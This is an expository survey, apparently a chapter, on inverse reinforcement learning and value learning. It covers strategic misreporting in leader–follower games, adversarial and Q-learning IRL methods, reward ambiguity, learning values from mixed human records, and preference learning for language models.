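Waiting doesn't remove every conflict. Suppose the leader gets 0.6 or 0.2 from its first action, depending on the follower's response, and the follower hardly cares which response it gives. The leader's second action gives the leader 0.5 and the follower 0.6. Whether the leader should prefer its first action depends on which response the follower prefers, and that preference may be too small to detect in the time available. The follower could lose almost 0.6 per round if the leader plays its first action, and the leader could lose 0.1 if it plays its second. Donahue and colleagues prove that, for this reason, any pair of algorithms will sometimes leave at least one player with an average loss that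 stays above some fixed amount, compared with players who know all the rewards.

They therefore propose a more lenient standard that allows for small mistakes by the other player. By this standard, if the leader waits, both players' total losses grow in proportion to T^(2/3), ignoring logarithmic factors, where T is the number of rounds. A game 1,000 times as long has about 100 times the total loss, so the average loss per round shrinks. This assumes that the follower's choices steadily improve and that neither player picks its learning method to manipulate the other. A follower who knew that the leader would ignore the early rounds could start pretending later.

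### Making honesty pay

A leader can remove the follower's incentive to lie by playing the same strategy against every type of follower. To choose that strategy well, the leader needs to know how common each type is. It also gives up the benefit of adapting to each type, though Gan and colleagues show how a leader can sometimes keep most of that benefit.

In the paper's example, a ranger patrols one of two areas and a poacher attacks one. The ranger gets 1 for catching the poacher in area 1, 0.99 in area 2, and −1 for missing the poacher. A caught poacher gets −1. There are two equally common types of poacher. A successful attack is worth 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2 to type A, and 1 in either area to type B.

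Against a poacher known to be type A, the ranger should spend 75% of its time patrolling area 1. Against type B, it should split its time equally. But if a type A poacher pretends to be type B, the ranger splits its time equally, and the poacher attacks area 1 and gets a payoff of 1 instead of 0.

The solution is for the ranger to patrol area 1 just over half the time when the poacher appears to be type B. A real type B then prefers to attack area 2, which barely lowers the ranger's payoff. A type A poacher pretending to be type B must also attack area 2, for a payoff of −1/3, so it does better by being honest.

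| Ranger's approach | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Adapts, and poachers are honest | 0.25 |
| Adapts, and type A imitates type B | 0 |
| Same patrol for everyone | 0 |
| Adapts, with the adjusted patrol | 0.2475 |

This defence assumes that the ranger knows all the possible types and their probabilities, and that poachers believe the ranger will stick to its announced policy. It also assumes that an impostor never stops pretending. If a type A poacher could pretend to be type B until the ranger had fixed its patrol, the poacher could then attack area 1 and get about 1 again. The ranger would have to notice this and respond.

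Gan and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that makes honesty best for every type, and that the best such policy does at least as well as the best single strategy. Finding the best policy is fast for a small, fixed number of types, but with many types even a good approximation is NP-hard to compute. The best policy is easier to find if the leader can choose randomly between several strategies for each reported type and requires honesty to be best for every type.

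A learner can also use evidence that the observed agent doesn't control. In the poaching example, the types differ because black-market prices change, so a ranger who tracked those prices might identify the type without relying on the poacher's behaviour. This assumes the ranger already knows how prices affect what poachers want. If the ranger learned this from past attacks, poachers who were imitating another type may have distorted the lesson.

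For learners that combine many people's values, Wu and colleagues leave defences to future work. When values lie on a single scale, a standard defence is to estimate each person's target separately and take the median. With targets of −0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the median is 0.3. The first person can't lower it by claiming −1, and can only raise it by claiming more than 0.3. But the learner has to know which labels came from which person, because someone who could pose as several people could move the median.

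## Large state spaces and unfamiliar situations

Larger games create two problems for a learner like Rossi's. Maximum entropy IRL plans over every state of the game each time it adjusts its weights, so it needs more computation as the number of states grows. The record also covers only some of the situations the learner will meet, and faster computers don't solve that problem.

### How fast the states multiply

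The pot game has only six states in which a player can move. Apple Picking has at most 16 × 15 × 2⁶ = 15,360 states, because the partner can be in any of 16 cells, the learner can be in any of the other 15, and each of the six apples is either there or gone.

Rossi reduced this number by leaving the learner's position out of the demonstrations, which left 16 × 2⁶ = 1,024 states. This was reasonable because her scripted partner ignored the learner. However, a reward that doesn't depend on the learner's position can't represent a partner that wants to stay near the learner, keep away from it or get in its way.

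An 8 × 8 grid with 12 apples has up to 64 × 63 × 2¹² states, or about 16.5 million. With four actions and 100 time steps, one backward pass would need about 6.6 billion calculations, and Rossi's learner makes 50 passes each time it recomputes the weights.

The algorithm also needs transition probabilities, which Rossi's learner estimates by counting what followed each action in its own games. A training run of 8,000 games with up to 100 moves each could reach at most 800,000 states, or 5% of the states in the larger game, so the learner would have no counts for the rest.

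Rossi suggests replacing the weighted sum of features with a neural network. This allows more complicated rewards, but doesn't solve the computational problem by itself, because the algorithm would still have to plan over every state to predict how often the partner visits each one.

### Estimating the sum from samples

Z, the sum of exp(reward) over every possible run, takes a lot of computation to calculate exactly. A learner can estimate it by drawing runs from some policy q, dividing each run's exp(reward) by that run's probability under q, and averaging the results.

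For the player who shared in 40 of 50 games, exp(reward) was 4 for sharing and 1 for grabbing, so Z = 5. If q picks each action half the time, sharing gives an estimate of 4/0.5 = 8 and grabbing gives 1/0.5 = 2. These average to 5, but a small sample could be far off. If q shares 80% of the time, both actions give exactly 5. The best policy to sample from is therefore the one the reward predicts, so the learner keeps training q to match its current reward.

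Adversarial IRL does this with a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability that a move came from the observed agent and not from q:

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + q)

Here f is a learned function of the state and action, and q is the probability that the sampling policy picks that action. The learner adjusts f to distinguish the two sources and q to make them harder to distinguish. If training succeeds, D is 1/2 for every move, and exp(f) equals the probability that the observed agent makes that move. For our player, f is ln 0.8 for sharing and ln 0.2 for grabbing, a difference of 1.39, as in maximum entropy IRL.

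This doesn't require a list of states or a table of transition probabilities, but the learner must be able to play the game many times, at least in simulation.

*Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and Ermon, 2019) extended the method to several players, each with its own discriminator and sampling policy. Villin and Dimitrakakis later tested an adapted version under the name MAAIRL.

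The method assumes a noisy equilibrium that players would reach by taking turns revising their actions. Each player favours actions with a higher long-run reward, given the others' current actions. Yu and colleagues fix the rationality parameter at 1 and assume the equilibrium is unique. The probability of a joint move in this equilibrium is too hard to calculate, so they instead fit the probability of each player's move given the others' moves. They prove that the two approaches agree as the number of demonstrations grows.

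They also split f into a reward estimate and a shaping term, which can be added to a reward without changing the best policy. The shaping term can then capture shaping effects, keeping them out of the reward estimate.

Yu and colleagues tested this on simulated particles that move around a plane. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In another, a speaker had to guide a listener to the right landmark. The demonstrations were 200 games of 50 steps each, played by agents trained on the true rewards. The comparison method, MA-GAIL, also trains policies against discriminators, but those discriminators don't contain a separate reward. The table gives average total rewards.

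| Policy | Covering landmarks | Speaker and listener |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | −43.2 | −12.71 |
| Adversarial IRL | −47.5 | −12.73 |
| MA-GAIL | −52.8 | −12.81 |
| Random moves | −391.3 | −125.8 |

Adversarial IRL roughly halved the gap to the demonstrators in the first task. In the second, both methods were so close to the demonstrators that the comparison shows little.

In a competitive task where one agent tried to keep another from its target, the inferred rewards had an average correlation of 0.69 with the true ones, compared with 0.45 for MA-GAIL. The method made larger games manageable, but the rewards it inferred were only a rough guide to what the players wanted, because a correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in the true rewards unexplained.

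### Averaging over the other players

MAMQL, the method introduced in *Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025), learns Q-values for each player and derives the rewards from them, without training a reward function and a policy against each other.

A Q-value in a game normally depends on every player's action. Four cars with three actions each have 3⁴ = 81 joint actions, so each car would need 81 Q-values in every state. MAMQL instead learns one Q-value for each of a player's own actions, averaged over how the other players tend to behave, so each car needs only three per state. It assumes that players choose actions with Boltzmann noise based on these averages.

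Training raises the rewards implied by the recorded moves and lowers the values of states that the learned policies reach in their own games. The average reward of an action is then its Q-value minus the discounted soft value of the next state. A second network is trained to produce a reward over joint actions that matches these averages.

But different rewards can have the same average. In the coin game, A plays heads a quarter of the time, and B earns 3 if both play heads, so B's average payoff from heads is 0.75. The average would be the same if B earned 0.75 for heads whatever A played. If A started playing heads half the time, heads would be worth 1.5 to B under the true reward but still 0.75 under the alternative. Once the policies have settled, MAMQL needs a further criterion to choose between these rewards.

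Haynam and colleagues tested MAMQL in three simulated environments:

- In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour, and purple gems worth six times as much that they can only collect together.
- In Overcooked, two chefs make and deliver onion soup.
- In the driving task, four cars cross an intersection, with a reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing.

IQ-Learn is the single-agent method that MAMQL builds on. The "joint" version below gives each player a Q-value for every joint action.

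| Method | Gems (per agent) | Overcooked | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrators | 14.42 | 24.3 | 1.72 |
| MAMQL | 13.05 | 13.23 | 1.71 |
| IQ-Learn, joint | 11.45 | 8.48 | 0.31 |
| IQ-Learn, separate | 8.65 | 0 | −1.14 |
| Behavioural cloning | 4.55 and 4.35 | 0.01 | −0.14 |
| Adversarial IRL | 2.04 | 0.01 | −1.62 |

MAMQL almost matched the demonstrators at driving but earned only about half their reward in the kitchen. It converged after 4,000 to 13,000 games, compared with 31,000 to 45,000 for joint IQ-Learn.

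The figure for adversarial IRL was 100,000 in all three environments, which looks like a limit on training time. It also scored below plain copying in Gems and the driving task, although it had done well in Yu and colleagues' own tests. A better-tuned version might have narrowed the gap.

Needing thousands of practice games per estimate would be a serious drawback for a learner in Rossi's position. The learner would need a simulator in which it could play every role, and it might have to retrain whenever its partner changed. Sampling and averaging also don't resolve the ambiguity between possible values, and both methods estimated altruism poorly in Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests.

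### States the observed agent never visited

Suppose a cell is on the partner's way, but the partner never enters it. Maximum entropy IRL predicts some visits, so the cell's weight falls and the learner infers that the partner dislikes the cell. This inference is sensible because the partner could easily have gone there.

If the cell is far away, the model may predict only one visit per 1,000 games, which makes the gradient about −0.001. With Rossi's step size of 0.01 and 50 rounds, the weight of a feature that marks this cell would change by about 0.0005, so the estimate would stay close to its starting value. If the starting weights were random, the learner would be adding random rewards in that part of the grid, which is where it begins in Apple Picking.

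Rossi's patch ignores the inferred reward outside the partner's recorded states. This removes these meaningless estimates, but it also loses the main advantage of a reward over a copied policy, which is that a reward can be used in new situations.

The patch also requires the current state to match a recorded one exactly. A state includes which apples are left, so if the learner takes an apple that was always there when the partner stood in that cell, the state no longer matches and the inferred reward disappears. In the larger game, Rossi's record of 100 games contains at most 10,000 states. The game has 262,144 states even if the learner's position is ignored, so the patch would switch off the inferred reward almost everywhere.

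Adding nothing in unfamiliar states also biases the learner. If the inferred reward is −0.2 in every recorded state and β is 1.5, the learner loses 0.3 for each step in those states and nothing elsewhere. It then has a reason to avoid everything the partner has done, even if the partner was content with all of it.

A Bayesian learner could handle this more gradually by giving the inferred reward less influence where the plausible rewards disagree. It would still need a prior that treats the value of unfamiliar states as uncertain rather than zero.

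### Which features carry over

Whether a reward is informative about a new state depends on its features. Rossi chose raw features for Apple Picking that each correspond to one cell, so evidence about an apple in one corner does not help the learner value an apple in another. On an 8 × 8 grid, the learner would have to estimate 64 weights and could not confidently reuse any of the old ones.

The distance to the nearest apple, one of the rejected hand-made features, means the same thing on any grid, but it doesn't show which side the apple is on. A designer could add "distance to the nearest apple on the partner's side", but would first have to guess that the partner cares about sides.

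A neural network can learn its own features. Convolutional networks, which Rossi proposes for future work, apply the same pattern detector at every position, so what they learn about an apple in one cell can carry over to other cells. But a more flexible reward can fit the same record in more ways. If the partner always collects apples by the same route, a network could fit the record by rewarding the apples, the route, or both.

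### Rewards that fit the record but miss the task

Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a reward that fits the data from one that fits the task. They describe a task by its set of acceptable policies and call a reward aligned with the task if every acceptable policy earns more than every unacceptable one.

Suppose that a policy is acceptable if it clears the grid of apples, and that the demonstrator always takes the same route. One candidate reward counts apples, and another counts time spent on the recorded route.

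| Policy | Reward for apples | Reward for the route |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded route, clears the grid | 6 | 10 |
| Different route, clears the grid | 6 | 4 |
| Recorded route, leaves the last apple | 5 | 9 |

The demonstrator's behavior is optimal under both rewards, so both fit the recorded behavior. But the route reward ranks a policy that fails above one that succeeds. A learner that used it might do well in the original grid and fail as soon as something blocked the familiar route.

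Zhou and Li's remedy, called PAGAR, keeps every reward that fits the record well enough and looks for a policy that does reasonably well under all of them. It measures a policy by its regret, the difference between the most that any policy could earn under a reward and what this one earns. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train one policy, the antagonist, to do as well as possible under the current reward.
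2. Train a second policy, the protagonist, to catch up with it.
3. Change the reward to widen the gap between the two policies, while still fitting the record.

The protagonist is the policy the learner keeps. Suppose a wall now blocks the recorded route. A detour earns 6 for apples and 3 for familiarity, while staying on the familiar part earns 2 and 5. The detour's largest regret is 2 and staying's is 4, so PAGAR selects the detour. But the scale of the rewards matters here too. If the familiarity reward were three times as large, the largest regret would be 6 for the detour and 4 for staying, so PAGAR would select staying.

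Zhou and Li prove that this approach finds an acceptable policy if the set of rewards contains ones aligned with the task and some policy does well enough under every reward in the set. A learner can't check the first condition without knowing the task. Zhou and Li suggest starting with a small set and adjusting it based on the results, which requires someone who can recognise a good result.

PAGAR was tested on mazes where the agent sees only a small area in front of it. Ten demonstrations recorded in one maze were used to train agents in three different mazes, where PAGAR did better than the three imitation methods it was compared with. In the same kind of maze, it also needed less practice than a standard method when given only one demonstration.

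In four simulated movement tasks, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the average score in three and left it unchanged in the fourth. Each average came from only four runs. All the tests measured success at the task, so they show that considering several rewards can protect a learner from a bad one, but they don't show that PAGAR identified the demonstrator's own reward.

### Partners whose values change

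Rossi's learner regularly replaces its record, but it can still be wrong for a while after a partner's values change. Suppose a partner has been sharing in 80% of games and switches to 20% halfway through a batch of 50. The partner will have shared in half of that batch's games, so the learner infers that the partner doesn't care either way, which was never true, and acts on that inference for the next 50 games.

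A batch of 10 games would reveal the change sooner, but the estimates would be about √5 ≈ 2.2 times as uncertain, and the learner might mistake ordinary luck for a change of values. Rossi suggests keeping both a simple short-term model and a more accurate long-term one. A large disagreement between the two would suggest that something had changed.

A partner that stops sharing may now want different things, may have become better at getting what it always wanted, or may be responding to a change in the learner's own play. The learner should revise its estimate of the partner's values only in the first case.

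### Records that mix several kinds of people

Larger records often come from many people. If half of them always share and half always grab, a single reward fitted to the whole record would be wrong for all of them, because it would imply indifference between sharing and grabbing.

Koev (2026), in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, studied this problem in driving. Koev trained simulated drivers of three kinds and mixed their records in equal parts. The drivers' reward had an individual part, for making progress, and a social part, for yielding to other cars and not forcing them to brake:

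total = cos α × individual part + sin α × social part

A driver cares only about its own progress at α = 0°, weighs it equally with the social part at 45°, and cares only about the social part at 90°.

Koev's learner uses IQ-Learn with an added penalty that pulls the inferred reward towards a chosen α. This is meant to let the learner learn how to drive from everybody in the record while the designer chooses the social style. Koev first tried this on small grids. The larger had 12,096 states, few enough to calculate the drivers' best policies exactly.

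Koev then applied the method to a simulated intersection, where the car observes 70 continuous numbers. Even if each number could take only two values, there would be more than 10²¹ combinations, so Koev used a neural network. The table shows how the trips ended.

| Chosen α | Crashed | Arrived | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 24% | 58% |
| 0° | 29% | 55% | 16% |
| 45° | 23% | 46% | 32% |
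| 90° | 11% | 1% | 88% |

The penalty clearly changed how the cars drove. Koev also calculated an angle from the rewards each car earned, which was 0° for a target of 0°, 30° for 45° and 131° for 90°. The car with the 90° target mostly stood still, and the demonstrators trained at 90° never arrived either. A reward that counts only the effect on other cars gives a driver little reason to cross.

At 45°, the learner crashed slightly less often than the demonstrators of that kind (23% against 25%). Koev takes this as evidence that the learner had learned caution from the other drivers, but the difference is within the variation between runs. Koev had planned to add malicious drivers to the record but ran out of time.

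The simulator supplied the individual and social rewards for every recorded move, and Koev used them to calculate the penalty. The experiment therefore shows that a designer who knows those rewards can choose a style from a mixed record, but not that a learner can find out what each driver wanted.

Multi-intent IRL attempts this by assuming several types of people, estimating a reward for each and working out which type produced each run. It takes more computing and needs enough evidence to tell the types apart. If 80% of recorded games end in sharing, everyone may share 80% of the time, or 80% of people may always share and the rest always grab. With two games from each person, we would expect 32% of people to share exactly once under the first explanation and nobody to do so under the second. With only one game from each person, the two explanations fit equally well, however many people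 the learner observes.

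## From one player's values to aligned AI

The case for aligning AI by learning from people's behaviour has four premises:

1. People's values are too hard to write down as a reward function.
2. People's behaviour carries evidence of those values.
3. An AI system can infer the values from that evidence.
4. A system that acts on the inferred values will benefit people.

Stuart Russell turned this case into three design principles in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). The machine's only goal is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) leave out the uncertainty when they summarise these principles in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, the machine should know how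 the preferences are defined.

This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to accept correction. Suppose a machine assigns its plan a 60% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 2 on average. Letting the person stop the plan if it is bad is worth 6. Even if the person misjudges the plan 30% of the time, letting them decide is worth 3. A machine that was certain the plan was good would expect no benefit from letting them decide.

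This protection lasts only while the learner is uncertain, and a longer record of interactions can make the learner confident in the wrong values.

### Why not write the values down?

Apple Picking rewards an agent for apples and slightly penalizes it for moving. To make the agent considerate, a designer would have to choose how much to reward it for its partner's apples, and check that this didn't make it give everything away. The Future of Life Institute's *Value Alignment and Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a grant summary for work led by Stefano Ermon, describes balancing individual gain against the benefit to the group as a particular difficulty of designing rewards for games with several agents.

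People write down values in laws and codes of conduct, and a language model can follow an instruction such as "leave some for the others", but such texts rarely specify how to trade one value against another. Even a precise rule can be ambiguous, as an example from Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues shows. A driver cares twice as much about efficiency as about sustainability, and can take a short route through a congested city centre or a longer one by motorway.

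| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) | Total, with efficiency counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| City centre | −1.8 | −2.0 | −5.6 |
| Motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 | −5.4 |

The motorway has the higher total, although the city centre scores better on the driver's more important value. If we measure fuel in units twice as large, the fuel scores become −1.0 and −0.6. The city centre then has the higher total, −4.6 against −4.8, even though the written rule, "efficiency counts twice as much", hasn't changed.

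The driver's choices avoid this ambiguity. A driver who takes the motorway shows that, in the original units, efficiency counts less than 2.67 times as much as sustainability. Choices between other routes would narrow this range.

### What a value means and how much it counts

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues infer values in two steps. The learner first learns what each value means in a particular setting, which they call the value's grounding. Experts compare pairs of runs on one value at a time and say how much better one run is, and a neural network learns a reward for that value from these comparisons. The learner then observes an agent's actions and uses maximum entropy IRL to infer how much weight the agent gives each value.

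They tested this on simulated agents with known weights. In one test, a firefighter in a game with 1,200 states balances professional practice against saving as many lives as possible. In the other, drivers choose routes through 714 road segments based on the Shanghai road network. The last column of the table shows how often the inferred reward ranked two random runs in the same order as the true reward.

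| Test | True weights | Inferred weights | Same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter (practice, lives) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.401, 0.601 | 99.3% |
| Driver (fuel, comfort, time) | 0.33, 0.67, 0 | 0.286, 0.667, 0.047 | 99.6% |
| Driver (fuel, comfort, time) | 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.148, 0.405, 0.447 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about fuel, but the learner gave fuel a weight of about 0.15. Faster roads in this network also tend to use less fuel, so a driver in a hurry looks a little like one who wants to save fuel. This error hardly affects predictions on the same roads. But if the city built a fast road that used a lot of fuel, an assistant with these weights might avoid it even though the driver would gladly take it.

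The simulated agents chose by the kind of weighted sum that the method assumes. In the IRL step, the learner also had the agents' complete policies, whereas a real learner would have only a limited number of recorded runs. The results show that the method works when its assumptions hold, but Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the findings would generalise to real data.

### Altruism in an online kitchen

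Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, inferred rewards from how real people played a game. They recruited 300 US adults (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) to play a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research had described Latinos in the US as more collectivist on average.

Two chefs worked in separate halves of a kitchen, and each earned 10 points for every onion soup delivered within 60 seconds. In the first round, the participant had onions close to the stove, while the other chef had a longer walk. The other chef was a computer program, although participants didn't know this. It called for help whenever it passed the bridge between the two halves empty-handed. The participant could put an onion on the bridge, which helped the other chef but took some of the participant's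 time.

Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it was less than half the standard deviation within either group (0.28 and 0.21), so a person's group only weakly predicts how much they will share. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and Oliveira and colleagues mention gender as another influence on behaviour, so culture may not explain the whole gap.

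Oliveira and colleagues then extracted 2,958 short runs from the first round, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when they put it on the bridge or in their own pot. Only 476 of these runs ended in sharing. The researchers used a version of maximum entropy IRL with a neural network to infer a reward from each group's runs. For comparison, they also inferred rewards separately from the runs that ended in sharing and from those that didn't. The table gives two of the inferred values, scaled so that having onions in one's own pot is worth 1.

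| Runs used | Onions in own pot | Other chef has an onion |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 1 | 0 |
| White participants | 1 | 0.08 |
| Latino participants | 1 | 0.27 |
| Only sharing | 1 | 1 |

#### Does the altruism carry over?

Oliveira and colleagues first applied the inferred rewards to six new kitchen layouts. In all six, sharing had a higher value relative to cooking under the reward inferred from the Latino group than under the one inferred from the White group.

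They also designed a donation game in which one agent starts with 5 units of money and another with 2. Both have random expenses of 1 or 2 units at each of 100 steps, and both receive occasional income, but the second receives much less. At each step, the first agent can keep its money or donate 1 unit. An agent using the values from the Latino group donated more often than one using those from the White group.

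However, the researchers had translated the rewards by hand, turning "the other chef has an onion" into "the other agent has money" and "onions in own pot" into "I have money". An agent counted as having money whenever its balance was above zero, so extra money was useful only as protection against running out. Under these rules, we would expect an agent that puts a weight of 0.27 on the other agent having money to donate more than one that puts a weight of 0.08 on it. The game therefore shows how agents with the translated values behave, but doesn't test whether the translation was right.

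Testing this would require people from both groups to play the donation game, as Oliveira and colleagues suggest for future work. They acknowledge that the results might not match. In an earlier study, Maasai men played a trust game differently when the researcher described it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving.

Another result from the kitchen shows how much behaviour can depend on recent events. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side, and the program helped a random half of them. Those it helped shared about twice as much in the third round as in the first, while the others shared about as much as before. The rewards were learned only from the first round, and none of their features recorded whether the other chef had helped before, so they couldn't predict this change. The participants may have become more generous, or they may have always wanted to return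 favours. A learner would need to watch them in both situations to find out.

The study supports the premise that people's behaviour is evidence of how much they care about others, at least on average across a group. But the stakes were low, because participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered, so putting an onion on the bridge lost them only points.

### Learning a community's rule

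Some values are rules that a community follows. In Biancacci's apple-gathering game, private areas protect the apples because an agent with its own area doesn't have to worry that another agent will take the last ones. A newcomer has to infer the rule from seeing the residents keep to their areas.

A new policy trained on Biancacci's inferred reward learned this rule and soon stopped taking apples from the wrong area. It also left enough apples for more to grow, although the demonstrators in that experiment had used theirs up.

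A policy that had previously learned to gather apples everywhere still had trouble following the rule after 100 training games, and Biancacci concludes that learning from scratch worked better. If this is true more generally, inferred values could be harder to apply to systems already trained for another purpose.

But the experimenter had confined the demonstrators to their areas, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have followed the rule if they could have broken it, or how much they would have given up to follow it.

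### When a person sees a different world

A person may also avoid an option because they don't realise it is available. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman called Alice who wants coffee. She prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but she can reach the bakery's courtyard only through a building. The building is unlocked, but Alice thinks it is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. A learner that assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

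Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a task a construal. Their solution is to infer the construal together with the reward:

P(reward, construal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | reward, construal) × P(reward, construal)

Suppose the learner initially thinks Alice is equally likely to prefer either place and, whichever she prefers, has a 30% chance of not knowing about the door. If she makes no mistakes, she will visit the restaurant with probability 1 if she prefers fast food and 0.3 if she prefers the bakery. After seeing her visit the restaurant, the learner should still assign a probability of 0.3/1.3, or about 23%, to her preferring the bakery. If Alice later chooses the bakery in a place where both are in plain view, the only remaining explanation for her restaurant visit is that she prefers the bakery and didn't know about the door.

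The researchers tested this on three simulated mazes with shortcuts that were easy to overlook. One simulated person ignored the shortcuts and could reach their preferred goal in only one maze, so they went to the other goal twice. This led a standard learner to confidently infer the wrong preference, while the learner that also considered construals inferred the correct one.

Rane and colleagues then showed the same behaviour to 100 people and asked which goal the person preferred. In the difficult case, 70% answered correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People's answers correlated more strongly with the joint model than with the standard one (0.97 against 0.76), but both correlations use only four cases.

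They also derive an upper limit on how much reward a learner can lose by ignoring construals:

loss ≤ γ × largest reward / (1 − γ)² × mismatch

The mismatch measures how far the person's beliefs about the outcomes of actions differ from the truth, and is 2 if they are completely wrong about some action. With a mismatch of 2 and γ = 0.9, the limit is 180 times the largest reward. But no two policies can differ by more than 20 times the largest reward at this discount factor, so the formula is useful only when the mismatch is small, and not in a case like Alice's.

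Considering construals helped in these tests because the researchers knew what people might overlook. Outside the laboratory, people might overlook countless things. For example, people who don't apply for financial support may not want it, or may not know they are eligible. A learner can consider the second explanation only if its model includes it.

People can also mean different things by the same value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that "fairness" may mean balanced give and take or an equal distribution of work. Suppose a woman does more than her share this week because a colleague covered for her last week. A learner that understands fairness as equal work would infer that she doesn't care much about fairness, even though she may be helping because she sees it as give and take. Their method assumes that everyone in a society shares roughly the same grounding, which they acknowledge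 may not hold in a multicultural society.

### Whose values should count?

Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the central task is to find fair principles for aligning AI that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the one true morality. Inverse reinforcement learning can help describe how those beliefs differ, but it doesn't determine which principles are fair.

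Fitting one reward to everybody can completely hide the differences between people. An earlier study, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025), instead sorted people into groups and estimated a separate set of weights for each. Its data came from 388 people in Switzerland, who made 3,492 choices between hypothetical train journeys.

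Their method has two competing aims. The groups should represent their members well, which the researchers measure by how often a group's weights predict its members' choices. The groups should also differ clearly, so that there are no more of them than necessary. Putting each person in a separate group would represent everyone best but wouldn't summarise anything. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this approach to tasks with many steps, using simulated societies.

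A system that has learned what each group wants still has to choose between them. Suppose a plan is worth 1 to each of 60 people and −2 to each of 40 others. A majority benefits, but the total is −20. Someone has to decide whether the system should follow the majority, maximize the total or prioritize the people who would lose the most.

Adding up the values is harder than this example suggests, because a record of choices doesn't determine the scale of the values. If the 40 people choose more reliably than the other 60, a learner that assumes λ = 1 for everyone could infer a loss of 2 when the real loss is 1. It would then have rejected a plan whose true total is +20.

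One reply is that any method of aligning AI has to decide whose values count, and that inferring them separately at least makes the disagreement visible. This seems right, but it weakens the premise that acting on inferred values will benefit people. Oliveira and colleagues warn that a system can learn a group's prejudices as easily as its generosity. They suggest adding filters that monitor what the system learns from and how it acts, to prevent discrimination or other violations of laws and social principles. Someone would have to write down the standards for these filters, so inferred values could only partly replace written ones.

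### The same estimate can help or exploit

Suppose a system infers that a traveller would pay up to 40 for an earlier train. A personal assistant could use this estimate to buy the ticket whenever it costs less than 40. A seller could use it to charge 39. The inference is the same in both cases, but somebody gave the system a different goal. In Rossi's design, for example, changing the sign of β can turn a helper into an exploiter.

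Exploiting a person may also require less knowledge than helping them. If several rewards explain a person's behaviour equally well, they predict the same behaviour in the same situation, and an exploiter often needs only that prediction. The owner of the fast-food restaurant can raise prices after noticing that Alice always comes, without knowing why, whereas a helper has to find out that she would rather be at the bakery. Ambiguity about values is therefore likely to be a greater problem for systems that help people than for those that exploit them.

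Oliveira and colleagues also warn that someone could use inferred cultural values to make an AI system imitate a person's culture and gain their trust. A human con artist can do this too, but an AI system could do it to a great many people at once. They call for research into when such imitation is harmful and for safeguards against it.

Russell's principles would rule out exploitation, since they make the machine's only goal to realise human preferences. But a designer has to choose to follow them. If people suspect that a designer hasn't, they have a reason to hide their values, which would make it harder for even an honest system to help them.

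### How language models learn what people want

Developers of language models rely mainly on stated preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization, a related method, adjusts the language model from the comparisons without training a separate reward model. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that feedback on language models usually takes the form of such comparisons instead of numerical scores.

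The usual formula for the reward model, called the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(reward of A) / (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B))

This is the same choice model we used for the player who shared in 40 of 50 games, so RLHF has the same problem of scale as IRL.

Developers can choose what to ask. They can show people two answers that differ in only one respect, or ask about situations that nobody has faced, whereas a learner that only watches has to wait for a revealing choice. But people don't have to act on the preferences they state. A traveller may say that fuel matters and then take the fastest route, and a person who rates an answer doesn't usually have to live with its consequences.

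Comparisons from different people may also fit no reward at all. Suppose three equally large groups rank three answers as follows:

| Group | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, no set of rewards can match all three majorities. Cai and colleagues describe methods that instead look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. Without that penalty, the policy in this example would give each answer a third of the time. This prevents any group from dominating, but it also gives everyone their least favourite answer a third of the time.

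Some developers also write principles down. Anthropic, for instance, has trained its Claude models with a written constitution, and uses AI feedback based on written principles in place of some human comparisons. A language model can often apply a word like "honest" sensibly without a formal definition. This makes values seem easier to write down than they were when designers had to express each one as a reward function in code. But written principles still depend on learning from human behaviour, because the model learned what the word means from an enormous record of how people use it, mostly in writing.

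#### Inverse reinforcement learning on text

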